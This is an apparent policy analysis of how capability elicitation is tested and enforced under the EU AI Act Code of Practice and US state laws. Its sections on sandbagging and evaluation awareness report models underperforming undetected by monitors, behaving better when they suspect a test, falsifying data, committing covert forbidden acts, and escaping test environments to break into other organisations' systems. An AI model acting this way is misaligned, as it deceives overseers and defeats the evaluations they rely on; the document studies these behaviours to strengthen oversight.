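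### Which versions count as "the model"

In the Code's glossary, "model" in the context of risk assessment generally means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. The Code uses "including" to introduce a minimum, so a signatory cannot drop any of these groups from its assessment. A widely used version may be weaker than the most advanced one and still do more harm because millions of people have it.

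A developer does not have to repeat every test on every version. If the strongest version without safeguards cannot do a task, a weaker one probably can't either. But the strongest version may differ from one risk to another. A version tuned for programming could be better than the flagship at breaking into networks but worse at virology, so a developer that tested only its flagship might miss the version most capable of cyberattacks.

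Where the Code compares models with each other, its glossary defines "model" more narrowly, as a single version. So if a company uses the exemption for similar models to show that its cheap version is no more dangerous than a safe reference model, it has shown nothing about its flagship.

Signatories must also describe in the Model Report which versions they sell or use, how the risks and safeguards differ between them, and how their test scores compare. If a widely used version has no scores, the AI Office should be able to see that from the report.

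### Who gets access to which version

Under Appendix 3.4, a developer's own testers must have access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They must also have access, as appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Independent evaluators who test the model before release get access under the same appendix.

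Measure 3.5 requires the developer, after release, to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to whichever version of the model on the market is most capable with respect to the risk in question. The developer must also give them access to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to the written reasoning of both versions where available.

The words "if it exists" leave a gap, because no provision expressly requires a company to build a helpful-only version. A company without one can hand over whatever version has the fewest safeguards, which may refuse almost as often as the product. Appendix 3.2 narrows this gap by requiring that testers be able to fine-tune the refusals away if the relevant attackers could. Even if no attacker could, a developer that holds the weights would struggle to explain why its testers accepted refusals that further training could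 have removed.

"Without safeguards" can also mean different things, because some safeguards are separate from the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and others are part of it, such as training to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports cyberattack tests on Astra "without production safeguards", in which it scored 100% on one benchmark of turning software flaws into working attacks and 42.4% on another. The phrase most naturally means that the filters were removed, which leaves open whether the model could still refuse.

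AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with safeguards switched off. The model still refused to go ahead in 64% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test by 凤凰网科技.

The version can also change between the test and the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluator Apollo Research examined a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI also cautions that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. To judge whether a model has improved, a reader therefore needs to know which version produced each score.

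### Stronger versions that stay inside the company

Under Measure 3.5, outside evaluators see only the model on the market and a version of it with fewer safeguards. Companies often have stronger models in-house. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) considers whether the AI Act covers unreleased models, following a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Andrš concludes that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act, and that companies cannot assume otherwise.

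Under the Code, the testing required for an in-house system depends on whether it is a version of a model on the market or a separate model. If it is a version, the glossary's definition covers it as one of the "most advanced" versions. If it is a separate model, the company must complete the full assessment, including state-of-the-art elicitation, "at least before placing the model on the market". A separate model that is never placed on the market might therefore never need the full assessment, and only the lighter tests would apply.

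The glossary does not specify what separates a version from a new model. Its examples of versions are models that are fine-tuned for different purposes or have different tools or safeguards. A successor with six more months of training does not fit any of these examples well, and the company decides whether to call it a version or a new model.

Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only sorts the company's email would be excluded. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that writes much of the code for the company's next product. A model that breaks into another company's systems has plainly affected outsiders, but by then it may be too late for testing to help.

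The Code's purpose favors including strong in-house models, especially for loss of control, because they may have wide permissions. OpenAI's policy already requires safeguards for internal use of a model with Astra's cyberattack abilities. The company also introduced alignment tests that can block such a model from internal use. However, a company could drop such a policy, and alignment tests measure how a model behaves rather than how capable it is.

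### When a refusal looks like a failure

Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions about dangerous biology and answers 50 of the other 70 correctly. The same responses give a score of 50% if testers count refusals as failures, 71% if they leave refusals out, and 80% if they count refusals as successes.

OpenAI reports two of these figures for Astra's biology tests. It uses *probes*, automatic detectors, to find refusals, then calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On one test it also treats "safe completions" this way, in which the model replies but leaves out part of the answer. The table shows the results on the four tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Each threshold is based on how well human experts did.

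| Test | Threshold | Original score | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changed the verdict on one test, which covered hands-on knowledge. The difference there equals 16 of the 60 questions. If Astra refused those 16 and answered the other 44, it got about 86% of its answers right, which is also above the threshold. But the refused questions may have been harder than the others, so 86% is only a rough guide.

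Martino Lena says that by counting refusals as successes, OpenAI chose to risk overestimating Astra's knowledge rather than underestimating it. Overestimating is the safer error for a company deciding whether to apply stronger safeguards, and OpenAI did treat Astra as having reached its "High" level for biological risk. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI presents it as an ordinary technical step when it is partly a judgment about values.

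The adjustment works badly for comparing models, because a model that knew nothing and refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in reported scores to its safety training. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* gives the same explanation and lowers its estimate of Astra's abilities.

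This could matter for the Code's exemption for similar models. If the reference model refuses often, its adjusted score is inflated, and a more capable new model that refuses less could match that score and qualify for the exemption. Testing helpful-only versions of both models would give a fairer comparison.

OpenAI used a helpful-only version for most of its tests of whether Astra could help an expert design something new and dangerous. That version scored close to the ordinary one. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only version did worse, scoring 0.35 to the ordinary version's 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. Removing refusals does not guarantee the highest score, so it makes sense to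 run both versions and keep the better result, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

AISI left out refusals when it measured how often Mythos 5.2 got out of a simulated secure environment without setting off an alarm. The model succeeded in 45% of the remaining runs. If the 64% refusal rate applied equally to this environment, the success rate would be about 16% with refusals counted as failures and about 80% with them counted as successes. Leaving refusals out makes sense if they aren't evidence about ability, but the tester then has to assume that the model would have done equally well on the tasks it declined.

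OpenAI's adjusted score, which it calls a "conservative upper bound", bounds only the effect of refusals. Better tools or further training might still raise the score, as OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in the system card. The adjustment also does not account for deliberate wrong answers, because they do not look like refusals.

### Recovering an ability that a model hides

Appendix 3.2 also covers sandbagging, which is hard to study directly because nobody knows the true ability of a model that may be sandbagging. Researchers instead train a model to hide a known ability and then try to recover that ability.

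In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even some behind a different password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successes, still often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no good examples to train on.

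*The Elicitation Game*, the later study of password-locked models discussed above, also built models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Better prompts recovered those abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks only fine-tuning did. A developer that saw prompting work on multiple-choice questions could have wrongly assumed it would also work on programming tasks.

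In December 2025, AISI published an "auditing game" that tested ten detection methods. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes raised the scores of the others too.

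A higher score after fine-tuning therefore does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This uncertainty matters less when testers only need to know whether a model passes a capability threshold, because they can recover an ability without diagnosing why it was missing. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the score from 38% to 55%, which was past the threshold, and the model was dangerous whether it had been holding back or had misunderstood the task.

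In these experiments, the researchers made the models underperform, and a model that came to underperform through its ordinary training might be harder to correct. Fine-tuning also depends on correct examples, which testers may not have for a task that no human expert can do. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, seems to be getting harder to detect in newer models. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests, the model could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. OpenAI adds that it is difficult to tell from a model's actions alone whether it failed deliberately. Because Astra was following instructions, the test is not evidence that it underperforms unprompted.

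Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. That reasoning is becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that, in AISI's tests, Astra wrote out no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

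### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. The Code lists this ability, usually called *evaluation awareness*, among the possible sources of risk. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model might strategically underperform to improve its chances of release or to avoid further training that would change its abilities or values.

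AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, presents the institute's latest findings from testing models before release. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. This does not show that the model believed it was being tested, and even that belief would not show that it changed its behavior. But at that rate, a tester with 500 runs would have only about 20 in which the model never raised the question. That is too few for a useful comparison, and those runs might be unusual in other ways.

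Experimenters can get a better comparison by manipulating the model's awareness of being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions (forbidden acts the model concealed) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test, so an ordinary evaluation would have made it look safer than it was.

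A much smaller experiment found an even larger effect in a newer model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment took a few days and used one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

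Models do not always write down that they suspect a test. According to Apollo Research, when Anthropic examined the internals of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated reviewers judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or even in which direction.

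Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehavior in its tests of Astra as substantial evidence either way, because testing lasted three days and Astra's reasoning often included statements that it was being evaluated. Across Apollo's tests, these statements appeared in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. One of the low rates came from a simulated research task, in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

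All of these experiments concern conduct, so they do not show that current models lower their capability scores when they notice a test. The difference between conduct and capability affects the remedy, because fine-tuning can recover a hidden skill but is a poor way to measure a tendency. If a tester trains a model to deceive and it then deceives, the result mostly reflects the training.

### What "minimise" can require without a reliable detector

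If "minimise" means using the best techniques available, as the less extreme reading suggests, a developer that cannot reliably detect deliberate underperformance has to use methods that work without detecting it. For dangerous skills, the experiments support fine-tuning the model on correct examples wherever testers can obtain them. A developer that only asked the model to try its hardest would be relying on the method a deceptive model could most easily defeat.

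When a test measures a model's conduct, a developer could be expected to estimate how much the model's awareness of being tested changes the result. It could do this by adding and removing signs of a test, or by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. According to Apollo, Anthropic suppressed this representation in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that certain kinds of misbehavior increased somewhat. Since at least one developer has used the technique, another would need a reason to omit it when a serious decision depends on the model's honesty.

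Apollo goes further and argues that outside evaluators should get activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. It also wants them to have any version of the model in which the developer has suppressed that awareness. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would gain from such a rule. Still, the proposal fits the Code, which already provides for activations "as appropriate". When the risk is deception, it is hard to see when they would be inappropriate, except on security grounds. The Code allows for security concerns by directing signatories to weigh the danger of wider access and protect the model accordingly.

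The duty could also cover the systems used to run the evaluations. IAPS notes that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them. A deceptive model could use that role to interfere with its own evaluation. Having people or a different model check the debugging work is a modest precaution.

The clause is harder to apply to training choices, because Appendix 3.2 governs evaluations. If a developer trains away every visible sign of bad behavior, later tests may find nothing even though the tendency remains. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to report the limitations of their safeguards. It gives the example of training on undesirable behavior in a way that makes future instances harder to identify.

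Developers' reports differ in how much space they give the subject. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section of less than a page on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The chapters on cyberattacks and manipulation have no section with that title.

The safety margin should cover any deception the techniques might have missed. In the o3 experiment, removing awareness multiplied the rate of covert actions by about 1.8, so a developer that measured 10% in a similar test might plan for 18%. But there is no good reason to expect the same multiplier in another model, and there isn't even a rough multiplier for deliberate underperformance on dangerous skills. Without one, a developer can still look at what earlier versions and comparable models could do. If last year's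 model scored 45% and a larger successor scores 20%, the developer should find out why before treating the 20% as grounds for lighter safeguards.

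## Staff, time, records and inspection

An inspector can find out who ran a test, how long they had, what they tried and why they stopped, but cannot see an ability that the test missed. Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code govern the people and resources behind an evaluation, and Measures 7.3 and 10.1 govern the records. The European Commission has had the power to check both since August 2026.

### Testers and their resources

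Under Appendix 3.4, an evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues list three "indicative" qualifications as alternatives: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having helped develop an established method for evaluating it; or three years' work in a directly relevant field. None of these concerns elicitation, so a virologist and a software engineer could hold all three between them without having built scaffolding or fine-tuned a model.

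The team must also have enough time to design or adapt its evaluations, debug them, run them and analyse the results "competently". The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Because this is only an example and the time has to suit the novelty of the method, a ten-day test is not automatically a breach, and a 25-day test of an unfamiliar kind may be too short. Twenty business days could mean 20 person-days of work from one tester or 120 from a team of six.

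The rules on money are vaguer about amounts but more specific about purposes. Computing budgets must be "adequate", including for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, so a budget with no room for repeats fails however large it is. Engineering support must cover finding and fixing software bugs and refusals that could artificially lower a score. This requirement is the part of Appendix 3.4 closest to elicitation, and the work leaves evidence such as bug reports, code changes and second runs. Software bugs can greatly affect results. In Starace's comparison of scaffolds, excluding the runs that a software defect had crashed doubled the measured effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

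The table sorts these requirements, and three from elsewhere in the Code, by how firmly they bind.

| Subject | What the Code provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Example |
| Testers' experience | Three years in a relevant field | One of three indicative qualifications |
| Computing budget | "Adequate", with room for long, parallel and repeated runs | Judgment, with minimum contents |
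| Staffing | "Adequate" | Judgment |
| Engineering support | "Adequate", with work on bugs and refusals | Judgment, with minimum contents |
| Search for outside evaluators | A public call open for 20 business days | Example |
| Samples in the Model Report | At least five per relevant evaluation | Binding number |
| Keeping evaluation documents | At least 10 years after release | Binding number |

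Both binding numbers concern records. Every figure for the effort itself is only an example or an indication.

Even if a binding rule set the amount of effort, meeting it would not by itself show that a company had elicited a model's capabilities well. Suppose two companies each give four testers 20 business days. The first team spends 16 days repairing its test software and the last four running plain prompts. The second starts with working software, reads hundreds of failed runs, rewrites its prompts and fine-tunes the model. Both can truthfully report 80 person-days. A low figure is more informative than a high one, because a team with three days and no engineer is unlikely to have elicited a new model's capabilities well unless it started with working tools.

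### Evaluators from outside the company

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model too. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience running model evaluations and secure ways of handling information. Under Appendix 3.4, the signatory must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission, which makes it harder for the signatory to learn the questions and train its next model on them.

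A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model qualifies as similarly safe, or if it searched early and failed to appoint anyone suitable. The Code's example of a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the lack of outside evaluators in its Model Report.

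The scope of this second exception depends on the terms of the call, which the Code does not set. If a developer offered three days' access under a strict secrecy agreement, few serious evaluators would respond, and the developer could then report that its search had failed. An inspector could still read the call alongside the applicants' replies and judge whether the developer had wanted to find an evaluator.

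Independence is also partly a matter of judgment. The glossary rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A fee for one project would probably not create dependence, but an organisation that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble qualifying as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on these questions.

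Outside evaluators have often had to work quickly. METR reported that it had limited time and access when it evaluated OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It used only simple scaffolds and expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores. Since then, the time available has ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, which is one reason it inferred little from the results. OpenAI could respond that Apollo had already run its tests many times on earlier occasions and that the Code gives 20 days only as an example.

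### What the Model Report must show

Measure 7.3 sets out what a signatory must tell the AI Office about its evaluations. The items that bear on elicitation are:

- a description of how testers elicited the model
- all results relevant to understanding the risks, with comparisons across model versions and test settings
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and the risks "with the model fully elicited"
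- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and other resources that internal and outside evaluators received.

The comparison with the fully elicited model shows how much the case for release depends on safeguards. The invented company's model scored 55% on cyberattack tasks after fine-tuning. Suppose safeguards reduce that to 6%. The AI Office would see that only the safeguards keep the model below the 50% threshold, and would examine them closely. If the company had stopped eliciting at 38%, it would have reported that as the fully elicited score. The safeguards would then have seemed much less important, and the comparison alone would not have revealed that the reported score was 17 points too low.

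The scores across test settings are harder to misread. If the company reported 22% with plain prompts and 38% with tools and repeated attempts, a reader could see that the score was still rising when the testers stopped. However, Measure 7.3 requires developers to compare the settings they used, but not to use any particular number of settings.

Five samples would probably reveal a fault that affects many runs, but could easily miss an occasional one. If a broken tool ruined half of the runs, the chance that five random samples would include at least one ruined run is 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 97%. If it ruined a tenth of them, the chance falls to 41%, and it would take 29 samples to reach 95%. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but it has to trust the developer to draw the samples at random unless it obtains the full set of runs.

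Outside evaluators can send their account of the access and time they received directly to the AI Office, instead of leaving it to the developer. This makes it harder for the developer to overstate what it gave them.

A signatory must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must file an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risk and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to explain how the signatory elicited the model's capabilities, so customers could use a model for up to three weeks before any official learned whether the testers had fine-tuned it.

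### Reasons that can wait for a request

Other records stay with the company until the AI Office asks for them. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory must keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including their results and strategies. It must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing any method it relies on to comply. It may keep this second set of information in different places and compile it only on request.

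This saves paperwork, but it also lets a company revise its stated reasons afterwards. Suppose a team decides in April not to fine-tune a model because the release date is close, and the AI Office asks about the decision in October. The team might then write a memo explaining that fine-tuning would have been disproportionate to the risk. An inspector would learn more from the team's messages and meeting notes from April. The duty to "keep track" implies that some record existed at the time, although the Code does not expressly require a dated one.

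The best record would let someone else repeat the test. Evaluations under the Code must be reproducible. The glossary suggests that a developer can show this by, for example, securely giving the AI Office adequate amounts of its test data, code and elicitation techniques, though a successful peer review might do instead. With those materials, an inspector could rerun the test and change one setting at a time.

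### What developers tell the public

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires publication of only a summary of the Model Report, with sensitive details removed, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must cover the results and safeguards at a high level, but the measure does not mention elicitation.

Voluntary disclosure varies a great deal, even among the three developers that reported elicitation techniques in the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison. Anthropic reported five attempts at long virology questions, flexible token limits in cyberattack tests and automatic summaries to keep long runs going. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at hacking challenges. Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in its cyberattack tests. For machine-learning research tasks, it reported using either 43 runs of 45 minutes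 or 16 runs of two hours, both of which total about 32 hours.

Another laboratory could compare its own practice with details like these. A reader can judge almost nothing from an entry that records only "tool use". None of the entries states how much staff time went into elicitation or how many points each technique added, the two facts most likely to show whether a team stopped early.

STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, is more systematic. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist has three items on elicitation:

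- the exact model version or versions tested
- the safeguards active during the test, and any changes to elicitation because of them
- the elicitation techniques, in sufficient detail.

To help readers judge effort, a report should also include other items on the list: the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores, results under alternative conditions, and which results would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Outsiders could then rely on a confidential elicitation method without learning how to use it.

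The standard grades how well an evaluation is reported, not the quality of the evaluation itself. A developer that used one plain prompt and one attempt could do well on all three elicitation items by describing both exactly, though readers would at least know that the test was weak.

By that measure, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is uneven. The biology results are fairly detailed, but the cyberattack results come from a model described as "without production safeguards", the ambiguous phrase discussed earlier. The second item in STREAM's list is meant to remove that kind of ambiguity, though the standard covers only chemistry and biology.

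### What the Commission can demand

The EU AI Act lets the Commission check a developer's account in several steps. Under Article 91 (text reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation), it can require the documents the developer drew up under Article 55 and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and then require corrective measures under Article 93. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include restricting access to a model and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

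Article 101, on fines, also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. This could matter a lot for elicitation, because whether a team fine-tuned the model is a question of fact, while experts may disagree for years about whether its methods were state of the art. A company that misreported its fine-tuning could face a fine even if nobody could prove that its testing fell short.

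The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for the Commission's own tests. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for any level of access that the developer's employees have, including the weights, the source code and the systems that host the model. It can set minimum connection speeds so that the developer cannot slow down a long test. It can also require the developer to switch off logging, which keeps the developer from learning the test questions.

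If the Commission had the weights, its testers could fine-tune the model themselves. If the model then scored 55% on a test where the developer had reported 38%, that would be far more direct evidence of under-elicitation than any record of staff or time spent. It would establish a breach only if the testers' method had been available when the developer ran its test, so the developer's records would still matter.

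The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. To assess their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months, which is a more specific test than the one in the Code's glossary. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a prima facie case of infringement and a risk of serious damage. A developer has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings.

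Staff may be the tighter limit. The unit with these powers had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for AI safety staff. If a proper retest takes five people 20 business days for each of the Code's four specified risks, testing one model from each of ten developers would take 4,000 person-days. That is about half of what 36 people can work in a year, and most of these developers release more than one model a year.

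The unit has help from the Scientific Panel, which has 60 members according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of the Commission's announcement. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on subjects that include model testing. Even so, the Commission will have to rely mainly on paperwork and run its own tests in only a few cases. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing use.

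### What the first requests asked

The Commission first used these powers in its requests of 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A Commission spokesman said the requests were mostly about safety and copyright (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

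Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions cover how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models in use (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that she again named "security, external evaluation and monitoring" in October.

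Elicitation does not appear in any of these descriptions. The closest subject is outside evaluators' access, which limits what they can elicit. The extra questions on Article 55 may well have covered elicitation, since that article contains the duty to evaluate. The Commission has not published those questions, so it is unknown whether any developer has had to explain to it, in a formal reply, how hard its testers tried to elicit capabilities.

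The first formal case may instead be about keeping tests contained. During the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin, the AI Office judged the documents volunteered by both companies insufficient and sent the companies formal requests. Uuk reports that follow-up questions in November covered the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

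Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The incidents also complicate the demand for more elicitation, because a model with better tools, longer runs and fewer safeguards is more likely to show what it can do but also more dangerous if it escapes. A developer could reasonably delay a demanding cyberattack test because containment is weak, but that would be a poor reason to release the model without the test.

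### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some outside evaluators work much more closely with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff members had access similar to employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

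Embedded evaluators could learn things about elicitation that a visitor with a few days' access could not. If a company's product team gets a model to score 60% on coding tasks and its safety team reports 45% on similar ones, an evaluator with an employee's access to both teams could notice the gap. They could also see whether the safety team had asked for more time or computing power and been refused. How much of this they examine will depend on their scope, and for now the companies decide whom to admit and on what terms.

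In November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The Code already lets the AI Office read some of the results of such evaluations, because a signatory must include in its Model Report any available reports from the outside evaluators it used under Appendix 3.5. That duty is subject to existing confidentiality agreements, so if an evaluator's contract treats the gap between the product team's score and the safety team's as a trade secret, the AI Office may have to use its own powers to find out about it.

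## Laws and bills outside the European Union

Under the Code, a developer must elicit a model's capabilities to a state-of-the-art level. Under American state laws, the required effort depends mostly on what the developer has promised in its *safety framework* (a policy for assessing and reducing the most serious risks from its models), which it must publish and follow. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

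### What California requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the amount at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. The text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) does not set a level of elicitation or prescribe any particular capability test.

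The closest provision requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers choose both the thresholds and the tests, so a developer could satisfy this provision by accurately describing a weak test.

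California's law requires a large developer releasing a new model to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer does not have to disclose how many attempts its testers gave the model or whether they fine-tuned it. The law encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but does not require them, so a developer need not follow a reporting standard such as STREAM. The legislature declared that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the law standardises only the topics that reports must cover.

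SB 53 also treats changes after training unevenly. Computing power used for later fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. A company that gave an old model much better scaffolding could therefore conclude that it did not need to write a new report.

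The law uses the word "elicit" in its definition of a critical safety incident. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it does so in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Testers therefore have one less reason to hold back, because bringing out deception in such an evaluation does not by itself create an incident to report.

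### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both laws provide for a published framework that explains the developer's approach to catastrophic-risk thresholds.

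Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If that authority extends to the contents of frameworks, the office could require developers to state which elicitation techniques they use, how many attempts they allow and when they stop. California's Office of Emergency Services has a narrower power under SB 53, to accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's own.

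New York's final RAISE Act omits the third-party audit that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An auditor could have compared a developer's promises about testing with its test records.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes Illinois's S.B. 315, the California and New York laws, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Under this approach, the developer decides how much effort to put into elicitation unless a law adds a separate testing standard.

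### How a promise becomes a legal duty

A large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the company commits in its framework to fine-tuning before every release and then skips it, it has broken the law, even though fine-tuning doesn't appear in the law as a testing method. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

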